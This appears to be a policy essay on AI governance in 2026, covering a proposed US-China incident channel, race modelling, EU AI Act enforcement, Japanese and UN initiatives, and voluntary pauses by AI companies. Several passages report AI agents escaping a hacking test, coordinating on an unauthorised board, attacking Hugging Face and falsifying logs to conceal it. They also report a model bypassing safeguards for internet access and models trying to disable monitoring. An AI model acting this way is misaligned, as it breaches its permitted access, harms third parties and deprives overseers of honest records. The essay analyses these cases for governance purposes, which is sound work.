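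Before the US and China can tell each other about serious AI incidents, each would have to make its major AI companies report them, Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA. Even then, a company may not realise at once that its own system is responsible. In the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A reporting law would therefore need to require companies to keep records that AI agents cannot alter.

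The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many reports that officials stop reading them carefully, while a high one could delay a warning until after the damage.

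Neither standard would necessarily cover a near miss inside a company, such as a model that tries to disable its monitoring and fails. These incidents are the most informative about loss of control, because they show what a system might do with weaker safeguards. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, does count unexpected behaviour during research as one of two main types of incident, along with deliberate attacks using AI. But companies and governments have more reason to keep quiet about a near miss that nobody outside noticed than about an attack that a foreign victim has already discovered.

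The messages also need to reach people who can understand them. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. If an agent is spreading through a power company's network, the operators need to know within hours which accounts it uses and how to shut it out, and a diplomat could not tell them this. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

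To explain how an agent broke in, the sender of an alert may have to reveal an unknown software flaw or how capable its newest model is. This trade-off between warning the other side and protecting secrets is a smaller version of the one Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons inspections. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit an alert to what the other side needs to stop the attack and leave out how the developer trained the model.

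Even a prompt, detailed alert is useful only if the other government believes it. A state caught hacking could blame a rogue AI agent, and a state whose agent really had escaped might struggle to prove that it hadn't ordered the attack. Regular reports of minor incidents would help, because each side could compare them with its own investigators' findings and learn how far to trust the other.

### The 1963 hotline

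The US-China dialogue on superintelligence is usually compared to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, important messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The first hotline carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and think.

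The 1963 hotline did not limit any weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban that summer, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968 and the first caps on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet nuclear stockpile had roughly tripled. This order of events suggests that rivals can set up a crisis link long before they are ready to limit arms. It is weaker evidence that the link led to the limits, because the Cuban Missile Crisis gave both governments a reason to want a hotline and arms limits.

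The AI channel more closely resembles a less famous agreement from 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They also promised advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond their own borders in the other's direction. Both governments knew which events required a message. A missile launch is also hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a network break-in by an AI agent can look much like one by an ordinary criminal.

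A crisis link only helps if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and the AI channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI incident could be over in minutes, so staff on both ends would need standing permission to respond without waiting for political approval.

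### Reasons to expect cooperation

American and Chinese networks are exposed to many of the same attackers. An AI agent that escapes from a company in California can break into a computer in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, and a criminal group with a capable model can attack both countries. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Each government can reduce these dangers at home, but it also depends on the other to contain the agents and criminal groups in its own territory.

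Beijing has also repeatedly called for human control of AI. In Washington, Xi said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026), and he raised the subject again in Shenzhen. Leaders who depend on tight control of their own country have reason to fear a technology that nobody can control. After the May summit, an institute at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

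Only two governments have to be persuaded first, which should also help. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could press other countries to accept it, much as MIRI's draft treaty proposes.

These arguments support different kinds of agreement. A shared fear of terrorists and criminals is a reason for non-proliferation, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated for decades while competing with each other. Bessent's May protocol on keeping models away from non-state actors fits this pattern. Even non-proliferation could be difficult, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released powerful models for anyone to download. To keep future models away from criminals, Beijing might have to restrict such releases, which have helped its companies win users abroad.

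Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. In the two-state example, this could matter a good deal, because two governments with the same interests may still race if one thinks the danger is imaginary. But the talks would have to change what leaders believe, and leaders may suspect that a rival who warns of terrible risks is trying to slow them down.

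### Reasons to expect little more

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talking as a way to understand the risks and build confidence.

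Both governments describe AI as a competition to win. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Bessent told CNBC that American companies must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the promise on military decisions had nothing to do with this competition. He may well be right, since a country can keep people involved in its military decisions without slowing its development of more capable AI.

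Trump's account is only second-hand evidence of what Beijing thinks about slowing down. Xi's own statements suggest something similar, though less bluntly. He said in Washington that competition should stay "within bounds" and described it as "a race of catching up with one another". In May China's foreign ministry said the two countries should promote the development of AI as well as improve its governance. China's leaders may see no conflict between human control and fast progress. The two would conflict only if safety research could not keep pace with the technology, in which case keeping AI under control would require somebody to delay development.

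The two governments also distrust each other's motives. In the spring, Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, wrote in a memo that Chinese groups were engaged in "industrial-scale" theft of advanced AI from US developers, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They expected the United States to tighten its controls, and it did so three days before the Shenzhen meeting, with new rules on renting advanced chips. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead.

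The dialogue now depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who say they like each other. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump has two years left in office, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. A limit on AI would have to outlast his term, and his successor could drop an understanding recorded only in meeting summaries.

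### Why a close race is dangerous

McGuire's point about China being close behind has a counterpart in theory. The political scientists Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe have modelled races in which states can trade safety for speed. A much simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how the size of the lead can affect the danger. It makes four assumptions:

- The first state to finish a powerful AI system gets all the benefit.
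- A state can save time by skipping some of the safety work. Skipping all of it creates a 30% chance of catastrophe, and skipping half creates a 15% chance.
- Both states know the size of the lead, and each would rather take the 30% risk than lose.
- Only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe.

Suppose the full safety work takes six months. The state that is behind can gain six months by skipping all of it. A leader with a three-month advantage has to skip half of its own safety work, or three months, to be sure of staying ahead. A leader with a six-month advantage doesn't have to skip any. The table also shows the case where the safety work takes a year.

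| Size of the lead | Chance of catastrophe if safety work takes 6 months | If it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 3 months | 15% | 22.5% |
| 6 months | 0% | 15% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

How much a US lead over China protects people depends on how long the necessary safety work takes. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind. That lead would be reassuring if the work took six months, much less so if it took a year, and hardly reassuring if it took ten years.

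The table gives American officials a reason to stay far ahead only if the leader uses its lead for safety work, and a company under commercial pressure may use it to build a still more capable system. If both states agreed to complete the safety work and did so, the chance of catastrophe would fall to zero in every row of the table, whatever the size of the lead, and the leader would still finish first.

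But a close race also makes cheating easier. If the leader is one month ahead and does all its safety work, its rival can win by secretly skipping a little over a month of testing. If the leader is six months ahead and the work takes six months, the rival could skip all of it and only catch up. So although closely matched states have the most to gain from an agreement, they also have the least time to detect cheating.

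The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the winner got 10 and the loser of a safe race still got 8. Winning with a 30% chance of catastrophe would then be worth 7 on average, so neither state would skip all its safety work to avoid losing. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore reduce the danger without any limit on training. Xi's remark that the competition should not be "a wrestle in which one either wins or loses" fits a race in which the loser also benefits, though neither government has said how it would share the gains.

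The last assumption is the least realistic. A state that finishes second can still release an unsafe system, so a large American lead would not protect anyone from a Chinese system whose developers skipped safety work, or vice versa. The trailing state may also cut more corners as it grows desperate. Close races are the most dangerous in this example, but a very unequal race could be as dangerous if the loser keeps developing its system.

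### When talks would become arms control

The promise on military decisions resembles arms control in that it concerns how states use weapons. But neither government has offered the other a way to check it, and it doesn't limit what either can build.

A working channel would be a first sign of progress. Outsiders could see whether the governments name the offices that run it, publish the kinds of incident it covers and require companies to report them. If one government warned the other about an incident that the victims had not yet noticed, that would be a stronger sign. Until then, the channel might carry only what the two governments could learn from the news.

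Advance notice of large training runs would go further. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on how many computing operations a planned run can involve before a company must tell its government, which would then tell the other. The notices would not restrict anyone on their own, but they would give both countries a common unit for measuring training runs and practice in using it. Daley's warning applies here too, because the notices would reveal how much computing power each country can assemble.

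The dialogue would clearly have become arms control if both governments published the same limit on training, applied it to their own companies and let each other's inspectors check a data centre. The limit would also have to be low enough to stop a training run that a developer wanted to do. A limit far above any planned run would be easy to sign, but it would not be tested until years later, when a company in one of the two countries asked to exceed it.

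## What the European Union, Japan and the United Nations add

The United States and China have not agreed on a limit for training runs, but EU law has included a compute threshold since 2024. A company that exceeds it takes on extra duties but can keep training. The EU and Japan produce few frontier models and the UN produces none, so their influence on the risk depends on whether American and Chinese developers have reason to follow their rules.

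### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model trained with less computation because of the model's abilities. It may need this power, because DeepSeek-V3's training took only about a third of the threshold amount.

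The threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The Commission has to update it when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will exceed it.

*Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Developers must also protect the models and their hardware against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

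A code of practice explains how to carry out these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each one, they estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the risk again. The EU therefore legally requires companies to study loss of control, but lets them make the first judgement of how much risk is too much.

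The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as signatories of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the law, but has to show the Commission in some other way that it does.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

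Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks with developers as the office's first choice, before it uses its formal powers.

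The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other, sent to companies that had not published the required summaries, covered copyright and training data.

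On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the AI agents that had escaped from tests. It asked about every case in which a model broke out, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel of independent experts that advises the office helped write the questions.

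Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said both companies had reported incidents, but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report on themselves.

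The office could do more checking with more people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Virkkunen has given a slightly higher figure for the safety unit, more than 40 of the office's 140 or more employees, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also opened a channel through which whistleblowers could report incidents that a company has concealed.

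Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers escapes from tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

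If courts accept this reading, the EU can act only after a model escapes. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own research and never sold it in Europe would have few duties under the Act until something went wrong, but preventing loss of control requires duties that apply earlier.

### Does access to the EU market make its rules global?

Supporters of the Act hope that companies that want to sell in Europe will follow it everywhere because they find one set of rules cheaper than several. Many companies did this with the EU's privacy law, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, reports that in a sample of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that mention the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. American companies are the largest group among them. But a company can mention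 the Act in its annual report without changing how it trains its models.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides better evidence about what companies do. It examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, 56 seemed to result mainly from regulation, chiefly data protection law. The paper found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models.

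The companies clearly want European customers, since they usually release their models in the EU and the United States at the same time. This gives the Commission some leverage. But the exceptions show that a developer can launch elsewhere first and release in Europe later, and it loses little if the delay is short. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a scholarly assessment of whether the Act will set a world standard, concluded that it was too early to tell from the evidence.

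Whether European rules protect people elsewhere depends partly on where a developer puts a safeguard. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so if European rules lead it to remove a dangerous ability during training, users in Brazil and Japan benefit too. If it only adds a filter that blocks certain requests, it can turn the filter on just for Europeans. Safeguards built in during training could spread the way separate ballast tanks spread among oil tankers.

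Neither kind helps much if the company refuses to sell. Virkkunen has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Keeping a dangerous toy off the market prevents the harm because people can't buy it. Recalling an AI agent would leave most of the danger, because the agent can attack a European hospital from a server in California whether or not Europeans can buy it.

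The American government can also cut off the access that the EU wants to regulate. In the spring, Anthropic let selected American companies and agencies test the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, while European banks and governments had no access (The Parliament Magazine, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). OpenAI gave the Commission access to its own new model, and a Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Then in June, Washington barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using two of Anthropic's best models, and the EU could only call for cooperation (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

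Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that governing a technology differs from controlling the capabilities that make it powerful. The events of the spring and summer support this argument. The EU can probably make American developers document and test what they sell in Europe, which may improve some models everywhere. It has no comparable power over what they build for themselves or for the US government.

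### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan has relied on voluntary rules. As chair of the G7, a group of large democracies, it started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. That October, G7 members agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limits, securing them against theft, sharing information about incidents and labelling AI-generated content.

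The United States accepted the code as a member of the G7. Binding rules would have been much harder for it to accept. About fifty countries later joined a group that supports the code. China belongs to neither the G7 nor this group.

Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme for the code. Developers answer a seven-part questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They described how they look for risks, who is responsible for those risks internally, how they use outside testers, and what they do after an incident.

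Most of the questions are about procedures. A company can say that it tests its models for dangerous abilities without saying what the tests found. The OECD does not check the answers, and nothing happens to a company that leaves one out or stops reporting. But anyone can read the Japanese-inspired reports, compare them, and later ask a company why it did not do what it had described. That is an advantage over the reports that companies send to the AI Office, which go through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission.

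Japan passed an AI law in May 2025. The law is mainly meant to promote AI, and the government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use it. A headquarters under the prime minister draws up a national plan. The government can investigate when someone's use of AI violates people's rights, and can then give advice and guidance. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the law contains no fines for those that don't.

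So neither the code nor the law requires a frontier developer to do anything, but they could still be useful preparation. If companies later had to give notice of large training runs, governments would need a common form and an office to collect it, and the OECD has both. The OECD would have to add numbers to the form, such as the amount of compute, and introduce some penalty for lying.

### Summits and the United Nations

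Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a limit they would set themselves. Later summits focused more on investment and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later was mainly about the benefits of AI.

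The most durable product of the series is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts write it, and some thirty governments nominate advisers. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between because the field moves too fast for a yearly report. The report describes what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work, but recommends no policies. It says experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The second edition warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

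The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes a yearly report that must not prescribe policy and does not cover military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss the subject but cannot adopt binding rules. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay opposed them.

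In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed another forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai that would coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. This appeals to governments that fear being left behind, but it is less clear what the organization would do about frontier risks. The United States is also unlikely to accept safety rules from a body hosted by its main rival. China would be just as suspicious of a forum run by the EU and Japan if most of its members were American allies.

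AI dominated the opening week of the General Assembly in September 2026. This account of the week draws on *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. On Monday, the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump opposed any attempt to govern AI internationally. The Security Council heard from three industry leaders the next day: Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue. They asked for cooperation between countries, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

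The industry's leaders took the unusual step of asking the Security Council for common standards. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a binding resolution. As with the Baruch Plan, a large majority can achieve little without the states that have the technology.

### An IPCC for AI

Many people hope that the UN panel or Bengio's report will do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did for the climate. The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings afterwards.

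A panel of this kind can establish what researchers know and how sure they are, which could bring American and Chinese leaders closer to a shared view of the danger. It could also agree on a standard way to measure dangerous abilities, which would bring AI closer to meeting the test of a measurable quantity. The panel cannot settle how much risk to take, because two governments may agree that a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the benefits justify it.

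The AI panels also have a harder time getting evidence. Anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but private companies hold much of the important information about frontier models. A panel that reads only published studies will learn about last year's models and depend on developers for the rest. The EU's scientific panel is better placed because it can suggest questions that companies are legally required to answer truthfully.

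Governments took a long time to turn the IPCC's findings into treaties, and the treaties were often weak.

| IPCC report | Treaty that followed | Years since the IPCC began in 1988 | What the treaty required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | Climate convention, 1992 | 4 | Reporting, but no binding cuts |
| Second, 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 | Cuts by industrialised countries |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 27 | Pledges that each country writes for itself |

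If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, it would drop to about an eightieth of its starting level in four years and to less than a ten-thousandth in nine. A threshold that a panel recommended at the start of such negotiations would be useless by the end.

Scientists gave governments a clear enough warning in 1990, but governments delayed mainly because cutting emissions was expensive. They signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, because replacing CFCs cost little. A scientific panel for AI could therefore speed up an agreement that governments already find affordable. It would do much less to bring about a halt if they think they would lose economic growth or their military position.

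### Is a pact of four better than a pact of two?

If the United States, China, the EU and Japan tried to negotiate limits together, the EU would bring a large market and an office that can already demand access to models. Japan would bring a reporting scheme that the United States has accepted. Dutch and Japanese companies also make equipment and materials that chip factories cannot easily replace. A developer could not easily escape a limit by moving if all four enforced it.

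Middle powers can also work on problems that the largest powers are not ready to discuss. In 1976 Sweden proposed that an international group of scientists study how to detect underground nuclear tests with earthquake sensors. The scientists compared methods and ran trial networks for two decades, while Washington and Moscow were often far from agreement. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they could base its monitoring system on this work. European and Japanese institutes could do similar work for AI, for instance by testing whether an inspector can confirm what a cluster of chips has computed without learning the developer's secrets.

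*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since Trump's party lost Congress in November. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that work with Congress would take time. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament wants the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

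People who think only the United States and China matter can reply that neither needs European or Japanese consent to build a frontier model or to stop building one. Each extra party brings its own demands and can hold up a deal, as the EU did when it helped block the final text at the climate summit in Antalya. Trump, though weaker, is still president and would have to negotiate any treaty, and he has just rejected the idea at the UN.

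The EU and Japan may not make convincing go-betweens either. Japan is an American ally and has signed the Pax Silica declaration, so Beijing has little reason to see it as neutral. American officials have treated EU technology rules as an attack on American companies. Switzerland, Singapore or Norway might find it easier to host talks, though they have less to offer the parties.

The case for an agreement between two governments is convincing for its start but not for its later years. A halt by two countries would last only until developers elsewhere caught up, so other governments would soon need to apply it too. Europe has Mistral, and both Europe and Japan have the engineers and money to attempt more. The EU and Japan could apply the halt sooner if they had laws ready. They would have more reason to prepare those laws if they had a say in the limits, which MIRI's draft does not give them.

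### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The Cuban Missile Crisis fits this claim, but the Baruch Plan failed after Hiroshima, so even an enormous shock does not guarantee progress.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of the crisis argument. Within about three months, it had contributed to formal questions from the European Union, a declaration by 22 countries and an agreement between the United States and China to set up an incident channel. None of these limits what anyone can build. A supporter of the argument can fairly say that the attack killed nobody and was too minor to count. But a crisis large enough to change policy might also be impossible to recover from.

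The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 gives a better idea of what governments can do quickly. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours, and Swedish workers discovered the radiation two days later. Governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion. They moved that quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

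A serious AI accident would probably have a similar result. Governments would agree on rules for warnings in the first months, but rules for the systems themselves would come much later unless governments had already drafted them. The rules for warnings could reasonably be based on the incident reports that the AI Act requires, but governments would need to extend the requirement to models that companies use only internally.

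## Voluntary slowdowns by AI companies

AI companies can act sooner than governments because they don't need a treaty or a new law to postpone a training run. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed or paused some of their training. Their leaders also endorsed pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack and was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

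METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. No person had told them to attack anyone.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done it. A developer can only stop what it notices, so this delay points to a weakness in any system that relies on companies to restrain themselves. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) cites a report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also hacked government websites in the United States and Australia.

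### The employees' letter and the first pauses

In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called on governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress. They found evidence that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

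One proposal would have governments set thresholds for automated research if pacing becomes necessary. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work, or into spreading existing AI faster. The proposal also calls for any policy to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A voluntary pause does badly by that standard because it disadvantages only the companies cautious enough to pause.

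OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each pause was short and covered only part of the company's work.

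### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, he argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could considerably reduce the danger, if researchers used the time for alignment. Sam Altman agreed almost immediately that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk expressed support.

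Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. A company can take only the first step alone. Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI followed.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with roughly the access of an employee, including a desk, an entry badge and a company laptop. An ordinary outside tester receives a model and examines its behavior, but an embedded evaluator can also check whether the company follows its own safety procedures, which could reveal problems in models the company never sells. This addresses a weakness in the EU's system, where the AI Office depends heavily on what companies report.

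In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR. According to Business Standard, METR reported the next month that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI. Few outsiders could have established this from published information. But the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving evaluators less access than employees have, to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem with weapons inspections. An evaluator can also only assess and report, and the company decides whether to stop.

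The second step conflicts with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore suggested that the US government grant waivers so that American companies could agree on safety standards. The third step would keep the same export controls that give China little reason to cooperate.

Eight days after the essay, an internal OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later described the "real competitive cost" of the pause.

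### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Donald Trump at the White House. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord's four commitments. Each company must set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and empower a team to run those controls. It must also hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

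The accord is voluntary, but it may have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. Cato also likes that companies choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license auditors, but this means a company can choose a lenient one.

According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the accord does not settle which agency should judge whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as a breach. The four commitments also do not limit how capable a model may be or how soon its successor may follow, so a company could honour all of them and still speed up.

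### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns most of its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

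Anthropic used the delay to protect the model's weights against theft and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

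Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to estimate how much. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is somewhat too low. If researchers keep finding better methods during a delay, the postponed run can start with those methods and recover much of the lost time. The staff transfers may therefore do more for safety than the delay.

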